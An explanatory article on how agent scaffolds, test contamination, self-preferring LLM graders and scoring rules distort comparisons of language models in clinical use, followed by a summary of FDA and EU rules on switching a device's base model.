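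*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) deliberately used three coding models with similar leaderboard scores and ran them twice in each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. The paper limits its argument to models of comparable strength and does not claim that this figure is universal. Within each scaffold, the best and worst models were 2.5 to 5.0 points apart. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 6 points among three equally good models with independent errors. The experiment is good evidence that scaffolds can matter more than the choice among similar models, but it gives little information about models that differ in strength.

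A scaffold can also suit one model better than others. DeepSWE-preview was trained to code in R2E-Gym, one of the two scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues used. The team wrote the other, a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, so none of the models had trained in it. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved at the models' recommended settings.

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
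| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4 | 34.4 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 | 34.9 |
| Gap | 32.1 | 0.5 |

Devstral-2 did far worse with R2E-Gym, which closed the gap between the models. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that R2E-Gym makes the choice of model almost irrelevant. A clinical team that develops its prompts and tools with one model and then tries others could create a similar problem, so it should report which model it used during development.

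Test answers in a model's training data can also distort the spread. *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* describes MIRA, a medical agent that ran on GPT-4o and worked inside a simulated health record. Its developers tested it on cases from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records from 2008 to 2019. During peer review, a referee pointed out that GPT-4o might have seen those records in training, and the team acknowledged the possibility. In a comparison of several models, such an overlap could make a scaffold falsely appear to narrow the spread. If two models are equally good at medicine but one has memorized the test cases, that model might lead by 90% to 70% without a scaffold. A scaffold that raises the other to 90% would then appear to close a 20-point gap that would not exist with new patients.

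Language models that grade answers may favor those from their own family. Several of the programs that scored MIRA also used GPT-4o, and the same referee warned of a possible bias toward answers in a model's own style. In response, the team had a physician check each type of judgment, and they report very high agreement, with no sign that the errors favored either the agent or the human doctors. Researchers comparing base models from different companies would have to repeat this check for each family. A scaffold that makes all answers look alike could also remove a grader's bias toward one style, which would bring the scores closer together even if the advice stayed the same.

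Even a fixed scoring rule can reward writing style. MIRA's instructions told it to list every drug a patient was already taking, but doctors often wrote that the patient should continue their usual medication. The original scoring did not count that phrase as a match, so MIRA matched 94.6% of the drugs while the doctors matched 5.1%. The team later gave credit for the phrase and reports that MIRA was still more reliable.

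### A better test

In a stronger experiment, researchers would first freeze the scaffold, including its prompts, tools, code and guidelines. They would then test models released afterwards, each with and without the scaffold. Nobody could have adjusted the scaffold to suit those models. The researchers should also decide in advance which models to include, for example every new release from five named developers that the hospital is allowed to use. Using recent patient records would reduce the risk that a model had seen the cases in training. If a new model cannot use the tools until someone changes the software, the researchers should report this, because the change is part of the work of switching models.

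Without assuming a normal distribution, such a test could estimate how often a new model would fail. The hospital would set a minimum standard and count how many models meet it. If six out of six do, the share of similar models that would fail could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 models without a failure. Few hospitals could test that many, so hospitals will usually have to test each replacement model instead of relying on a general claim about the scaffold.

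Leaving out one model at a time shows whether a result depends on any single model. The table gives the ratio of standard deviations in the stroke study with each model left out in turn.

| Model left out | Spread ratio, treatment | Spread ratio, cause of stroke |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.16 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.16 | 0.82 |
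| DeepSeek-R1-671B | 1.11 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.32 | 0.90 |

For treatment, the ratio stays above 1 whichever model is left out, so the lack of narrowing does not depend on any single model. For the cause of the stroke, the result reverses only when GPT-OSS-20B is left out.

The same approach can test whether a model's plain score predicts its treatment score in the scaffold. Each model's treatment score is hidden in turn and estimated from its plain score, using the straight line that best fits the other five models. These estimates are off by 3.3 points on average and by 5.9 points at worst. If the estimate is instead the average treatment score of the other five, it is off by 9.2 points on average. A hospital with results for several models in its scaffold could therefore learn something about a new model by first testing it without the scaffold. With only six models, however, the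 prediction can help select candidates but cannot replace a test of the full agent.

Researchers should also report case-by-case results, the worst model's score and the number of severe errors, such as recommending an anticoagulant to a patient with active bleeding. A scaffold could bring average scores close together while one model still makes severe errors more often than the others. Small tests can easily miss rare errors. If a model makes no severe errors in 45 cases, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 6.4%. If it makes none in 500 cases, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

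### Rules on changing the model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Some changes to an authorized device require a new submission, but a manufacturer can avoid submitting each one separately by setting the changes out beforehand in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects.

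The current version of the final guidance dates from August 2025. A plan could presumably describe a switch to a model that already exists. It is less clear whether the FDA would accept a plan that only lists the tests a future, unnamed model must pass. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes a research letter reporting that most manufacturers of AI devices had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP) between 2023 and 2025.

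In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, and it changes no existing policy. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the base model inside it.

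A consultancy's summary, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), describes how this could apply to a change of model. The manufacturer might have to retest the modified device on the same abilities, and could arrange this through a change control plan. The FDA also asks what should happen when the supplier, not the manufacturer, changes the model. It suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which suppliers could describe their models and commit to announcing updates. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate now for contracts that fix the model version and require notice of changes.

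The comment period ended on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Switching to a new base model may not count if the provider planned and documented the switch in the original assessment, but an unplanned switch that affects accuracy or safety probably would.

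These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted applies them from August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. In the meantime, manufacturers have to follow the EU's existing medical device law, which requires an outside assessor to approve some changes to higher-risk devices.
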